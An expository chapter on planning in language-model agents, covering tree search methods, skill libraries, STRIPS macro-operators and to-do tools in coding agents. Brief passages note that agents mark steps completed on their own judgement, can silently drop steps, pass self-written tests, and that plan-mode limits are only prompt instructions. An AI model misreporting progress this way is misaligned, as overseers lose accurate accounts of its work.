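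In controlled experiments, researchers gave an executor a subgoal that was impossible in the current state and recorded whether it immediately handed the subgoal back for replanning. GPT-5.6-sol did so 0.4% of the time, and 94.5% of the time when the researchers added the relevant facts about the state. Adding random facts or irrelevant text made no real difference. A design that waits for the executor to report a problem could therefore wait a long time, even with a strong model, unless something tells the executor which facts matter. In full runs with GPT-5.6-sol as planner and the related GPT-5.6-terra as executor, supplying correct facts from the simulator raised the success rate from 47.2% to 84.1%.

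Much of the disagreement came from misreading pictures. When Li and colleagues replaced screenshots with text, the rate of contradiction between two copies of GPT-5.6-sol fell from 41.6% to 2.5%, so coding agents, which mostly read text, may have less of this problem. Few real tasks come with a simulator that can supply the correct facts, so Li and colleagues also tried a method that needs no outside information. Whenever the two forms differ, code pauses the task and shows both models the disputed entries, which they discuss before continuing. On one of the puzzle sets, this raised success from 38.6% to 54.4%. The method would not help with the pricing file if both models had read "Test passed" and neither had looked at the file since, because their forms would agree.

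## Search over thoughts and search over states

An agent fixing the online shop's broken discount could edit the pricing file, look at the checkout page or undo yesterday's release. Most of the agents described so far choose one course of action and revise it as results come in. From 2023 onwards, researchers also built scaffolds in which the model generates several continuations at each step, and ordinary code stores them in a tree and selects which to extend. The search algorithms come from classical planning and game-playing programs, but the trees often contain quite different things.

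### Tree of Thoughts

Shunyu Yao, the first author of ReAct, was also the first author of Tree of Thoughts, a 2023 method whose best-known test is the Game of 24. The player has to combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) gives the example of 4, 9, 10 and 13, which has the solution (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). The method repeats three operations:

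1. **Propose.** The model writes several possible next steps, such as "10 − 4 = 6, leaving 6, 9 and 13" and "4 + 9 = 13, leaving 10, 13 and 13".
2. **Evaluate.** The model reads each result and rates how likely it is to lead to 24.
3. **Keep or backtrack.** In a breadth-first search, code keeps the few best-rated results and extends each of them. In a depth-first search, it follows one branch and returns to an earlier point when the ratings get too low.

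GPT-4 solved 74% of a set of 100 puzzles by searching a tree of thoughts, compared with 4% when it reasoned in a single pass. Each node of the tree holds the problem and the thoughts written so far. The model proposes a step such as "10 − 4" and does the subtraction in the same line, so no separate part of the system predicts the step's result.

### Predicting the next state

RAP ("reasoning via planning") predicts the next state in a separate step. In *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023) prompted the same model both to propose actions in the current state and to predict the state that would follow a given action. A path through the tree therefore alternates between states and actions, and the whole search takes place before the agent acts, as in a classical planner.

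One test of RAP used Blocksworld, a standard planning problem about rearranging stacks of blocks. Code listed the moves that the rules allowed, and the model predicted what each move would change. The program then added the new conditions to the state and removed those that were no longer true. This is almost the STRIPS update, except that the model predicts the add and delete lists anew each time. No general rule is stored, so the model could predict the effect of a move correctly in one branch and wrongly in the next.

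With LLaMA-33B, an open model from 2023, RAP solved 64% of problems that needed two, four or six moves. Step-by-step reasoning without search solved almost none. *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* measured the parts of such a search separately with a newer small model, Qwen3 14B. When the model could reason first, it predicted the next Blocksworld state correctly in 38 to 47 of 50 cases, depending on the prompt. If it were right in 45 of 50 cases and its errors were independent, it would have a $0.9^8 \approx 43\%$ chance of getting eight predictions in a row right.

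Making the tree more like a planner's did not help this model. With one prompt per step, Tree of Thoughts solved 47 of 50 problems, using an average of 330,000 tokens per problem. With separate prompts for the action and the resulting state, it solved 45 and used 686,000, probably because extra calls give the model more chances to make a mistake. In the same study, GPT-5 solved every problem it was given without search, so these error rates are weak evidence about the strongest models.

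### Trying actions in the environment

Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023) introduced LATS in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*. LATS carries out actions instead of predicting the states they would lead to. Each node holds the task and all the actions and observations so far, much like the context of a ReAct agent. To extend a node, the model proposes several actions, usually five, and the environment runs each one. The model then rates each result, and the scaffold combines this rating with a score for how often the model proposed the same action.

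LATS follows the best-rated actions until the attempt ends, and then uses the final reward to update the average value of every node along the path. If the attempt failed, the model also writes a comment on what went wrong, which goes into later prompts. This is a form of *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method known from programs that play Go. It chooses which child $s$ of a node $p$ to explore next by the highest value of

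$$\mathrm{UCT}(s) = V(s) + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(p)}{N(s)}},$$

where $V(s)$ is the average value of the child, and $N(s)$ and $N(p)$ are the numbers of visits to the child and its parent. The weight $w$, which Zhou and colleagues set to 1, controls how strongly the search favours options it has rarely tried. RAP uses the same rule.

Suppose that the bug-fixing agent has reproduced the fault and made ten visits to the point where it chooses what to edit:

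| Candidate edit | Average value | Visits | Exploration bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount calculation | 0.70 | 6 | 0.62 | 1.32 |
| Item count | 0.50 | 3 | 0.88 | 1.38 |
| Rounding | 0.40 | 1 | 1.52 | 1.92 |

The search picks the rounding edit, which has the lowest average but only one visit. If that attempt earns a reward of 0, the edit's average falls to 0.20 over two visits and its total to 1.29. The parent now has eleven visits, which raises the total for the item count to 1.39 and for the discount calculation to 1.33, so the search picks the item count next.

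LATS must be able to return to earlier states. For a question-answering task, the scaffold only needs to restore the earlier text. In the shop's project it would also have to restore the files, preferably in a private copy. With a private copy, the other programmer's late edit would go into the real project, and no branch of the search would reflect it. If LATS worked in the real project instead, returning to an earlier branch could erase the programmer's work. Zhou and colleagues list this requirement as one of the method's two main limitations, but note that many programming and web tasks meet it.

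### Counting the calls

The other limitation is the resources that search uses. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) observes that classical planning often ignores them, whereas search in language-model agents uses tokens and tool calls and causes delays. Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2024), in *Thought of Search*, calculated how many model calls each method needs. Let $b$ be the number of continuations per node, $L$ the depth, $m$ the number of nodes that Tree of Thoughts keeps at each level, and $T$ the number of trips down the tree in RAP and LATS. The table uses $b = m = 5$ and $T = 10$. Three steps are enough for the Game of 24, and the longest plan in their Blocksworld problems has 16 steps.

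| Method | Calls per problem | $L = 3$ | $L = 16$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | $L$ | 3 | 16 |
| Tree of Thoughts (worst case) | $bmL$ | 75 | 400 |
| RAP | $LT + bLT$ | 180 | 960 |
| LATS | $2LT + bLT$ | 210 | 1,120 |

One way to save calls is to drop the ratings. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (Pendurkar and Sharon, 2026) instead uses the probability that the model assigned to each thought as it wrote it. The method, Levin tree search, always extends the path with the lowest ratio of depth to probability. A two-step path with probability 0.5 has a ratio of 4, so the search extends it before a three-step path with probability 0.1, which has a ratio of 30. On a set of logic questions, Llama 3.1 8B reached 70.4% accuracy with this method and 49.0% with depth-first search on the same budget. Pendurkar and Sharon also prove a limit on how many nodes the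 search extends before it completes a line of reasoning, but that reasoning may be wrong.

### Comparison with a planner's search

| | Heuristic state-space search | Tree of Thoughts | RAP | LATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A node stands for | A set of facts | The problem and the thoughts so far | A predicted state | The actions and observations so far |
| Next steps come from | Operators | The model | The model, or code in Blocksworld | The model |
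| Outcomes come from | Operators | No separate prediction | The model | The environment |
| The score means | Estimated distance to the goal | The model's rating of a branch | Expected reward, built from scores such as goal conditions met | The model's rating and agreement score, updated with rewards |
| Two paths to the same state | Recognised by comparing facts | Usually stay separate | Usually stay separate | Usually stay separate |
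| Sound | Yes, if the operators are correct | No | No | Depends on the environment's checks |
| Complete | Yes, if it can search every reachable state | No | No | No |

In the Game of 24, computing 10 − 4 and then 13 − 9 leaves the same numbers as computing them in the opposite order. A planner that stores states as sets of facts can detect that it has reached the same state twice. A tree of text holds a separate node for each order, and the model has to rate both. Katz and colleagues estimate that, with the settings above, RAP and LATS would generate about twelve times as many states as their set of logic problems contains.

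*Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* handles duplicate states by asking the model whether each new state is novel. With depth-first search in Blocksworld, this cut average token use from 330,000 to 18,000, but the number of problems solved also fell, from 47 to 42 out of 50. The model was good at spotting repeated states. However, classical planners that search by novelty also discard new states that contain no sufficiently new combination of facts, and the model judged these correctly in at most one of 50 cases.

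An algorithm is *sound* if every solution it returns is valid, and *complete* if it always finds a solution when one exists. Katz and colleagues judge Tree of Thoughts, RAP and LATS to be neither. They suggest that researchers often give up completeness knowingly to limit the number of model calls. But they may lose soundness by accident, because a model that generates the next states can generate impossible ones.

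This criticism seems too harsh on LATS in some settings. The environment will normally reject an impossible action, and if it can also check the finished task, a solution that passes has worked. In the question-answering experiments, the agent received feedback from the environment on whether its answer was correct. In the programming experiments, however, the model wrote the tests that guided the search, so a program could pass them and still be wrong.

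### What counts as comparing alternatives

To pass the test for comparison of alternatives, a system must hold several candidate plans at once and choose among them by assessing where each would lead. Tree of Thoughts does this. Its code stores the candidates with their ratings, and swapping two ratings would make it extend a different branch. But a rating only estimates whether a branch will succeed, without describing what will happen along the way.

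That is why a tree of text fragments can pass this test and still have no action model. Suppose the tree contains two plans for the discount bug, and the model rates "edit the pricing file, run the test, submit" at 8 and "undo yesterday's release, run the test, submit" at 5, so the code picks the first. The tree does not record that submitting requires a passing test or that another edit would invalidate the result. The model may have used those facts when it gave the 8, but a program that had only the tree could not determine what to do after the late edit.

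RAP's tree also records the predicted state before and after each action, so a reader could see what the system predicts a particular edit will change. But the tree has no general description of editing, and in Blocksworld the preconditions are in code that people wrote.

Some scores do not predict outcomes. Levin tree search ranks paths by how likely the model is to write them, and RAP uses a similar score as one of its rewards. Pendurkar and Sharon's results suggest that the paths a model is most likely to write may well be good ones. But ranking paths by likelihood alone does not compare their outcomes, so it fails the test even when it finds more correct answers than a search that uses ratings.

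### Searching first or making several attempts

The woman with the letter could decide before leaving home which of two shops is more likely to sell stamps, or she could visit both. A classical planner chooses by predicting outcomes, as she would at home. A scaffold that runs an agent several times and keeps the best result is like visiting both shops, because it compares actual outcomes. LATS also acts before it chooses, but its attempts share their early steps, and the results of one attempt influence where the next one goes. This difference mostly disappears in the programming experiments, because each action was a complete program. LATS generated five programs at a time for up to eight rounds and kept the one with the highest value.

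Making many attempts often works about as well as a tree search. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that generating 150 direct answers to each Game of 24 puzzle and checking them with a reliable program solved 70% of the puzzles, against 74% for Tree of Thoughts at a similar cost. *Deliberate Reasoning in Language Models as Structure-Aware Planning* (2024) compares several methods on school maths problems, using Llama 3 8B. A majority vote over 32 answers was right 87.3% of the time and used about 5,200 tokens. Tree of Thoughts was right 83.0% of the time with 10,800 tokens, and RAP 86.2% with 18,600. The paper's own search method, which also trains the model, did better than the vote, at 92.6% with 12,400 tokens.

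There is better evidence that search helps in LATS. On 100 HotpotQA questions with GPT-3.5, LATS got 63% right using 50 passes down the search tree per question, whereas ReAct got 42% when the best of 250 separate attempts at each question was counted. Most of the advantage depended on the model's ratings. Without them, LATS scored 37%, about the same as ReAct with the best of 50 attempts (38%). In all these runs, the environment revealed whether an answer was correct, which rarely happens with real questions.

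### Having the model write the search code

Katz and colleagues object to calling a language model at every node. Such a search is sound only if it includes a mechanism that rejects impossible next states. That mechanism would have to be symbolic to guarantee correctness, and it may be able to generate the next states itself. They therefore propose using the language model to write the mechanism before the search starts.

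GPT-4 wrote two Python functions, one that lists the possible next states and one that checks for the goal. A person reviewed the code and sent errors back to the model. A standard search algorithm then used the functions without calling the model again. For the Game of 24, producing the functions took about two exchanges with GPT-4 on average. The search solved all 1,361 solvable puzzles in the collection and correctly reported that one more had no solution. Searching the whole collection took between 1.9 and 6.8 seconds, while a single GPT-4 call took about seven seconds at the time.

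The code also solved all 502 Blocksworld problems in under ten seconds. Katz and colleagues estimate that calling GPT-4 for every state in the same search would have taken about 14 days and cost over $1,000. They also estimate that, at 2024 prices, running their four sets of problems would cost $14,000 with RAP and $16,000 with LATS.

In the bug-fixing example, the model would write a function in which any edit to the pricing file removes "tests pass" and submitting is allowed only while that fact is true. Knowledge that was previously only in the model's weights would then be in code that a person can check before the agent starts. The function meets the requirement for an action model, but less conveniently than operators do, because a Python function need not list its preconditions and effects separately. A program building a triangle table might have to run the function and compare the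 states before and after.

The approach depends on someone being able to define the states and check the code, which is much easier for a puzzle than for an unfamiliar software project. There, the agent often edits a file to find out what the edit will do. The crossword comparison also favored the generated code, because Katz and colleagues gave the search ten possible answers for each clue, including the correct one, while Tree of Thoughts had to generate its own. Larger problems would also need a heuristic, which a model could write.

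### A layered world model

*GATS* (Williams and Nowicki, 2026) uses a selection rule like the one in LATS but replaces most model calls with predictions that take less compute. It first looks for a STRIPS-style operator for the action. If there is none, it predicts the action's most frequent effect in logs of earlier runs. If the logs don't help either, it calls a language model and saves the answer. GATS also merges paths that reach the same state, so it can reuse earlier predictions and values. If all predictions are exact and the search is thorough enough, each action it chooses lies on a shortest path to the goal.

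Williams and Nowicki compared GATS with versions of LATS and ReAct that used Llama 3.2, on artificial tasks with features such as dead ends and limited resources.

| | GATS | LATS | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 100 main tasks | 100% | 92.0% | 64.0% |
| Success on 120 harder tasks | 100% | 88.9% | 23.9% |
| Success on the coding tasks among these | 100% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Model calls per main task while planning | 0 | 37 | 13 |

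The zero leaves out about 50 calls for setting up the system, and another table in the paper lists about 60 calls per task for LATS with the same search budget. A more serious problem is that Williams and Nowicki supplied complete operators for every action, so GATS never needed its logs or a language model during planning. They acknowledge that this favours GATS. The results mainly show that searching with correct operators works better than relying on a model to predict what actions do. For open-ended tasks, they expect operators to cover about 60% of predictions, logs 30% and the language model 10%, but they have not measured this. Their published command for rerunning the main comparison also selects a backend called "mock", a name programmers normally use for a stand-in, so anyone repeating the experiment should check that it calls a real model.

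GATS bases its confidence in a prediction from logs on how many times the action has run, regardless of how often it had the same effect, and reaches full confidence after ten runs. In the discount bug example, if the shop's test had passed in six of ten logged runs, GATS would predict "tests pass" with complete confidence. The hand-written Validate operator has the same fault, but GATS would have learned it from data. The published planning loop also moves from one predicted state to the next without checking the real state. GATS would therefore need something like PLANEX, and a routine that checks the file, to detect the other programmer's edit.

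## Skill libraries and macro-operators

Most of the agents described so far discard their plans when a task ends. If the online shop reports another pricing bug next month, the agent has to work out again how to find the file, write a test and patch the fault. A skill library stores procedures, taken from earlier runs or written by people, for the agent to reuse. Shakey's software had such a library in 1972, and its entries contained information that most entries in current libraries lack.

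### Voyager

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, built an agent for Minecraft, a video game with no fixed goal in which players gather materials and make tools. The agent repeats six steps:

1. GPT-4 reads a description of the agent's possessions, surroundings and past results, and proposes a new task that is not too hard, such as making a stone shovel.
2. GPT-4 writes a program for the task.
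3. The program runs in the game. GPT-4 receives any error messages, along with feedback such as "I cannot make stick because I need: 2 more planks", and revises the program.
4. A separate GPT-4 call judges whether the task has succeeded and, if not, suggests what to change. After four failed rounds, the agent moves on to another task.
5. If the task has succeeded, GPT-3.5 writes a description of the program. The library stores the program under an *embedding* of that description, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
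6. For the next task, GPT-3.5 drafts a rough approach, and code retrieves the five programs whose descriptions are most similar to it. GPT-4 can call these programs from the new one.

Wang and colleagues also ran Voyager without the library. This version took 29 rounds of prompting on average to make iron tools, compared with 21 for the full system, and never made a diamond tool, which the full system did in one of three runs. On four unfamiliar tasks in a new world, the full system needed 18 to 21 rounds per task, and the version without a library needed 26 to 36. These averages come from three runs each with models from March 2023, so they are mainly of historical interest.

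The program for making a stone shovel counts the agent's sticks and planks and makes more if there are too few. It therefore handles some of its own requirements, but these appear only in its code. The description gives the program's purpose but may omit that making sticks uses up planks, which another program may need.

### Skill files

Many current agents use a simpler kind of library. A *skill* is a folder with a file called SKILL.md and, optionally, scripts, templates and reference documents. The Agent Skills *Specification* requires the file to begin with a name and a description of up to 1,024 characters, which should explain what the skill does and when to use it. The rest of the file can contain whatever the author likes. One optional field lists software that the skill needs, but no field states what must be true of the task before the skill is used or what the skill will change.

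Anthropic explains that the agent loads the name and description of every installed skill into its system prompt when it starts. It reads the rest of a skill's file only if it decides that the skill is relevant, and opens the scripts and reference documents only when it needs them.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) treats applicability conditions as a standard part of a skill. Unlike a planner's preconditions, they determine when an agent should retrieve and use the skill, not whether its steps are possible. Skill writers can describe preconditions and effects in the body of the file, but a program cannot count on finding them there. In *From Anatomy to Smells*, Hong, Imani and Ahmed (2026) listed 26 faults based on published advice on writing skills, and found at least one in over 99% of 238 skill files. With so many possible faults, this result reveals little about how well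 the skills work, but it shows how loosely skill writers follow any common standard.

Agents can also derive skills from their own past runs. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) mentions several systems that do this. ExpeL keeps lessons in plain language, ASI keeps programs as Voyager does, and Agent Workflow Memory keeps workflows. After fixing several pricing bugs, an agent might store the workflow "find the calculation, write a failing test, patch it, run the test again". This lists the steps taken in successful runs, but without further analysis it doesn't show which steps were necessary or whether their order mattered.

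### How much skills help

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and scaffold on 87 tasks in eight fields. Each combination tried each task three times without skills and three times with skills that people had written independently of the benchmark, and a program checked the results. The average success rate rose from 33.9% without skills to 50.5% with them, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. The gain was 28.8 points in natural science but 11.6 in software engineering, where models probably already know more of the usual procedures.

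These averages may overstate the benefit for ordinary work, because Li and colleagues rejected proposed tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Their agents also didn't have to search a large collection of skills, and *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that success rates fell when agents did. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark not designed around skills, finding and adapting skills raised the success rate of Claude Opus 4.6 from 57.7% to 65.5%.

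In the three combinations that Li and colleagues tested, skills that agents wrote for themselves lowered success by 8.1 to 11.5 points compared with having no skills. Some agents never found the skills they had written, and some of the skills contained errors stated with confidence. These agents wrote their skills before attempting the task, whereas Voyager stored a program only after running it and checking the outcome.

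Skills written by people can also reduce performance, as they did on average for 13 of the 87 tasks. The skills for one of these tasks, scheduling blocks of exams, favour integer programming, an exact mathematical method. When Cheng and colleagues ran the same task, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the Codex scaffold succeeded in all three runs without the skills and ran out of time in all three with them. In one of the runs with skills, it corrected a mistake in its formulation but then kept debugging until time ran out. GPT-5.5 succeeded every time with the same skills and scaffold, once by switching to a simpler method after its solver had stopped.

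Cheng and colleagues report that the same skills helped some combinations and hurt others on 32 of the 87 tasks. Chance could account for much of this. If skills made no difference to a task and each of the nine combinations solved it half the time, three runs per condition would still give about a 95% chance of at least one apparent gain and at least one apparent loss.

A skill can also seem relevant from its description but have a requirement that isn't met. In one task used by Cheng and colleagues, the agent had to clean up laboratory results with inconsistent units. The skill ranked most relevant converts medical units, but only if the agent already knows the original and target units. When the researchers instead ranked skills by how well they supported each operation in the task, a data-cleaning skill came first. Across 23 tasks, the new ranking raised the success rate of the top choice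 by 4.35 to 5.80 percentage points, or only three or four extra successes in 69 runs. The idea for the ranking also came from the same tasks.

### Turning a plan into a macro-operator

Shakey's software could store a plan as a *macro-operator*, which the planner could then use as a single action in later plans. Fikes and colleagues first had to make the plan more general. Their box-fetching plan, GOTHRU followed by PUSHTHRU, would have been of little use if it worked only for one box and one pair of rooms.

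Simply replacing each name with a *parameter*, a blank to fill in later, can make a plan too general or leave it too specific. The plan becomes too general when it includes an action that might work only in one particular room. In the example, the plan is too specific because the robot brings the box back to the room where the robot started, but the same two actions would also work if it pushed the box into a third room.

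The program therefore gives every occurrence of a name its own parameter, even where the same name appears twice. It then repeats the proofs that STRIPS used to show that each action was possible. If a proof works only when two parameters are the same, the program merges them, and if it needs a particular object, the program puts that object back. The result is

```
GOTHRU(d1, r1, r2)
PUSHTHRU(b, d2, r2, r3)
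```

The parameter `r2` appears in both lines because the robot has to enter the room that contains the box. The starting room `r1` and the final room `r3` can now differ.

Generalising a plan can also introduce a mistake. Suppose a plan pushes one box to one place and another to a second place. If STRIPS later used the same box for both parameters, the stored plan would appear to leave it in two places at once, although the second push would undo the first. STRIPS prevents this by applying the delete lists again. It records that the first box stays where the robot left it only if the two boxes are different.

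The plan goes into a triangle table, which records which step supplies each fact. From the table and the operators, a program can work out what the whole plan requires and changes, and do the same for many of its parts. These are some of the parts of the bug-fixing plan:

| Part | Preconditions | Facts added | Facts deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five steps | project open, bug reported | file located, test written, patch in place, tests pass, fix submitted | |
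| Locate to Validate | bug reported | file located, test written, patch in place, tests pass | |
| Locate to Patch | bug reported | file located, test written, patch in place | tests pass |
| Validate and Submit | project open, test written, patch in place | tests pass, fix submitted | |

The planner can also remove steps from the middle of a plan. In one example, Fikes and colleagues reduce a seven-step plan to its second, fifth and sixth steps, because the others don't help make the two required facts true.

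Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) tested macro-operators in STRIPS on a series of five problems. Planning time fell from 9 minutes 42 seconds to 3 minutes 54 seconds on the second problem and from about 14 minutes to under 5 on the fourth, but only slightly on the third. STRIPS could solve the fifth, which took eleven steps, only with macro-operators. They designed the series to show different ways of reusing a plan, so these savings are probably larger than usual.

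The library also needed pruning. The program erased any macro-operator that a larger one contained, which left two after the five problems. Fikes and colleagues warned that a system that never forgot a plan could end up with too many to handle. Current agents may have a similar problem. In SkillsBench, tasks that came with four or more skills gained 10.1 points, compared with 18 to 19 for tasks with fewer, although the tasks with more skills may have been harder in other ways.

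### Two skills in the wrong order

Suppose that the online shop's library contains two skills with these descriptions:

- `house-style`: "Reformats changed files to the shop's house style. Use before submitting."
- `submit-fix`: "Submits a bug fix. Use once the fix has passed its test."

The shop's server accepts a file only if it is in the house style and that exact version has passed a test. `house-style` can reformat a file at any time, and `submit-fix` works on any file that meets both conditions. But the two can fail in sequence if the agent tests its patch and then runs `house-style` followed by `submit-fix`, as the skill descriptions suggest. Reformatting changes the file, so the test result no longer applies and the server rejects the fix.

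With operators, a planner can find this problem before anything runs. Moose, a planner from 2026 that learns from example plans, works backwards from the goal and replaces particular objects with variables, two techniques that Fikes and colleagues introduced. If $G$ is the set of facts that must be true after an action $a$, Moose can work backwards through $a$ only if

$$\mathrm{Del}(a) \cap G = \emptyset.$$

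It then finds the facts that must be true before $a$ in the same way as the kernels of a triangle table.

Submitting the fix requires an open project, a patch, the right style and a passing test. Reformatting deletes the fact "tests pass", so it cannot be the last action before submission. Validate can come last because it deletes none of the required facts. Before Validate, the project must be open, the patch and the test must exist, and the style must be right. Reformatting deletes none of these facts, so it can come before Validate. The correct order is therefore to reformat, test with Validate, and submit.

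A capable model might work this out from the two descriptions, and would probably run the test again after the server rejected the fix. If the server made no such check, the shop would receive an untested file and the agent would get no error message. Adding the sentence "Run the tests again afterwards" to `house-style` could prevent this. Cheng and colleagues similarly recommend that skills specify which changes invalidate earlier checks, which amounts to a delete list in prose. Another advantage of operators is that they use the same names for the same facts, so a program can match what one action deletes with what another requires, even if different people wrote the two actions.

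Some newer systems add structure between skills. *SkillAligner* (2026) looks for skills that conflict, overlap or must run in a certain order, and combines them into one short guide. The guide would help here only if the system detected that reformatting must come before the test. MetaSkill, the system in *Where Natural Language Ends in Agents* (2026), goes further by using code to enforce a declared order. In the runs its developers audited, no skill ran out of order. But the code would also enforce a wrong order, such as testing, reformatting and then submitting.

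*GraSP* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to Shakey's software. It arranges skills in a graph with preconditions and effects, and checks each skill's preconditions before running it. If its information about the file was up to date, it would detect that "tests pass" had become false and could insert another test run. With DeepSeek V3.2 on household tasks in ALFWorld, GraSP scored 80.6 out of 100, against 74.9 for a ReAct agent with the same skills. Building the graph accounted for less than two points of this improvement, and the rest came from other parts such as memory and repair.

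Even written instructions about dependencies seem to help. Cheng and colleagues took 41 tasks that came with at least three skills and changed only the instructions for combining them. GPT-5.5 in Codex succeeded on 52.0% with no instructions, 52.9% with only the order of steps, and 58.5% with instructions stating which files each step needed from earlier ones. The other two combinations of model and scaffold also did better with dependencies than with an order alone. However, the researchers wrote these instructions by hand. The instructions describe files that one skill passes to another, much like the placeholders in LLMCompiler, so they would not necessarily show that an edit invalidates an earlier test result.

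### Plans, actions or knowledge

A macro-operator is both a plan and an action. STRIPS can use it as a single step with known preconditions and effects, or extract only the parts it needs. Voyager's library is better described as a set of actions. Each program began as a solution to one task, but later programs call it by name and don't reuse its steps separately. The scripts in a skill folder work the same way.

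The written instructions in a skill file are mostly knowledge for making plans. They resemble the methods of a hierarchical task network, except that the model has to interpret them and they may not state any preconditions. Bratman and colleagues would call them plans-as-recipes. The instructions in `submit-fix` aren't specific to any one bug, and they don't affect the agent's actions until the model opens the file. If the model then writes down steps for the discount bug, those steps may count as a represented plan, and the skill file is one of their sources.

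## To-do tools and memory files in coding agents

When a coding agent in a plain loop works out steps for fixing the discount bug, it writes them in a thought, which is soon thousands of words back in the prompt. Claude Code and Codex have both offered the model a tool for keeping a list of steps. On longer jobs, some agents also keep plans and notes in files that a later session can read. A to-do list has more structure than a sentence like "first reproduce, then patch", but it can seem more reliable than it is because a green tick looks like the result of a check.

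### Three formats for a list of steps

Claude Code's original to-do tool, TodoWrite, keeps three pieces of information about each step. According to Anthropic's *Todo Lists*, these are a description, a status and an `activeForm`, which is the wording to display while the step is under way. Once the agent has validated its patch, the list might look like this:

```
[
  {"content": "Find the pricing code", "status": "completed",
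   "activeForm": "Finding the pricing code"},
  {"content": "Reproduce the fault",   "status": "completed",
   "activeForm": "Reproducing the fault"},
  {"content": "Patch the code",        "status": "completed",
   "activeForm": "Patching the code"},
  {"content": "Validate the patch",    "status": "completed",
   "activeForm": "Validating the patch"},
  {"content": "Submit the fix",        "status": "in_progress",
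   "activeForm": "Submitting the fix"}
]
```

Each call to TodoWrite sends the whole list, so the model can drop or reword one step in the same call that marks another as completed. A user would have to compare the old and new lists to notice.

Anthropic later divided the job among four Task tools. `TaskCreate` adds one step and returns an identifier for it, `TaskUpdate` changes one step, and `TaskList` and `TaskGet` let the model read the steps back. A step can now also have a longer description, an owner and free-form metadata. Two further fields, `addBlocks` and `addBlockedBy`, link it to other steps. If validation is step 4 and submission is step 5, this call records that submission has to wait:

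```
TaskUpdate({"taskId": "5", "addBlockedBy": ["4"]})
```

This link omits the fact that connects the two steps, which a planner's causal link would include, so nobody could tell from this link which later events would make step 4 worthless.

Codex's `update_plan` is simpler. Each step has a text and a status, but no identifier or links. AGCodex's *plan_tool.rs*, from an offshoot of Codex, contains a copy of the code that handles calls to the tool. This code checks the format, passes the list on for display and returns "Plan updated". It doesn't store the plan, so the model can find the list again only in the record of its earlier calls.

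The Agent Client Protocol is a common format for messages between coding agents and the programs in which people use them, such as code editors. In the protocol's *Agent Plan*, each entry has a description, a priority (high, medium or low) and a status, which can be "cancelled" as well as the usual pending, in progress or completed. The agent sends the plan to the editor, and each update replaces the whole list. If an editor let the user cross out a step, these messages would not pass the change to the agent, and its next update would put the step back. The protocol also allows a plan to be a document with a file path, and a user's edit to that file could reach the agent if the agent read the file again.

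### Rules in code and rules in prompts

*Initial planning tool*, the code change that first gave Codex this tool, also added instructions for the model to keep exactly one step in progress until everything is done, mark each step as completed when it finishes, and explain any change to the plan. The tool's description in the AGCodex copy is slightly looser and allows at most one step in progress. The AGCodex code checks neither rule. It replies "Plan updated" to a list with three steps in progress, and also to a list with all five steps marked completed before any work has begun.

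| Rule | System | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| A status must be one of the listed values | Codex | Code, which otherwise rejects the call |
| Only one step may be in progress | Codex | The prompt |
| A step becomes "completed" only when the work is finished | Codex and Claude Code | The model's own judgement |
| A blocked step waits for the step that blocks it | Claude Code | Anthropic documents the link but no check |
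| A new list replaces the old one | Agent Client Protocol | Code in the editor |

Even a check that prevented Claude from marking blocked steps as in progress would achieve little by itself. Claude edits files and runs commands with other tools, so it could still submit the fix when it couldn't mark "Submit the fix" as in progress.

Claude Code also has a plan mode, in which the model studies the project and writes a plan before it changes anything. Ronacher (2025), a software developer, looked at the messages behind this mode and found that the ban on edits is an instruction in the prompt, with an exception for the one file that holds the plan.

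### A tick that outlives its test

If another programmer changes the online shop's pricing file after the test has passed, "Validate the patch" stays marked as completed in all three formats. Only the model decides when a step is complete, and none of the formats has a dedicated field for the version of the file that the test covered.

The user's screen is just as misleading. The first version of Codex's tool drew a twenty-block progress bar with a count beside it. With four of the five steps completed, sixteen blocks are green and the count is 4/5, both before and after the edit.

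If Claude Code adds its note that the file has changed, the model might set step 4 back to pending, and the blocking link would then let the list correctly show that submission has to wait. PLANEX, by contrast, returned to Validate automatically because a fact in its stored state had changed. Step 4's metadata could hold a fingerprint of the tested file, but a programmer would still have to write the code that resets the step when the file changes.

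These lists do better on separability than a plan in a thought, because a reader can tell which steps are current and which are finished. They do poorly on most of the other tests. A step such as "Validate the patch" describes an activity without giving a result that anyone could check. The formats have no fields for what a step requires or changes, or for plans that the agent considered and rejected. A model can write this information in a Task's description, but programs can't rely on it being there, as with skill files. The plan is also advisory, because no code reads the list to choose the next tool call.

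### Files that outlast a session

A long task can fill the context window several times. A scaffold can use a *context reset* instead of compaction, which clears the conversation and starts a new agent that has to pick up the work from files. Anthropic adopted resets because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early when it believed it was near the context limit, and compaction did not fix this.

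The contents of the files matter more after a reset. Within one long conversation, the model can compare its to-do list with the record of what it did. After a reset, the new agent has only the files and the project itself, so it may accept a mistake in the notes. Codex similarly lets a user who approves a plan clear the conversation before starting the implementation. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reports that since a release in November, Codex passes the full approved plan to the new session. Such a plan is unusually likely to govern what the agent does, because the new session starts with so little else.

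The simplest file of this kind is a progress log, where each agent records what it has done for the next agent to read. It counts as a plan only if the agent also writes down what should come next. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a more thorough record, a log of every session event, stored outside the context window. The scaffold can fetch any part of this log later, so information left out of a bad summary isn't lost, but the log contains no more of a plan than the conversation did.

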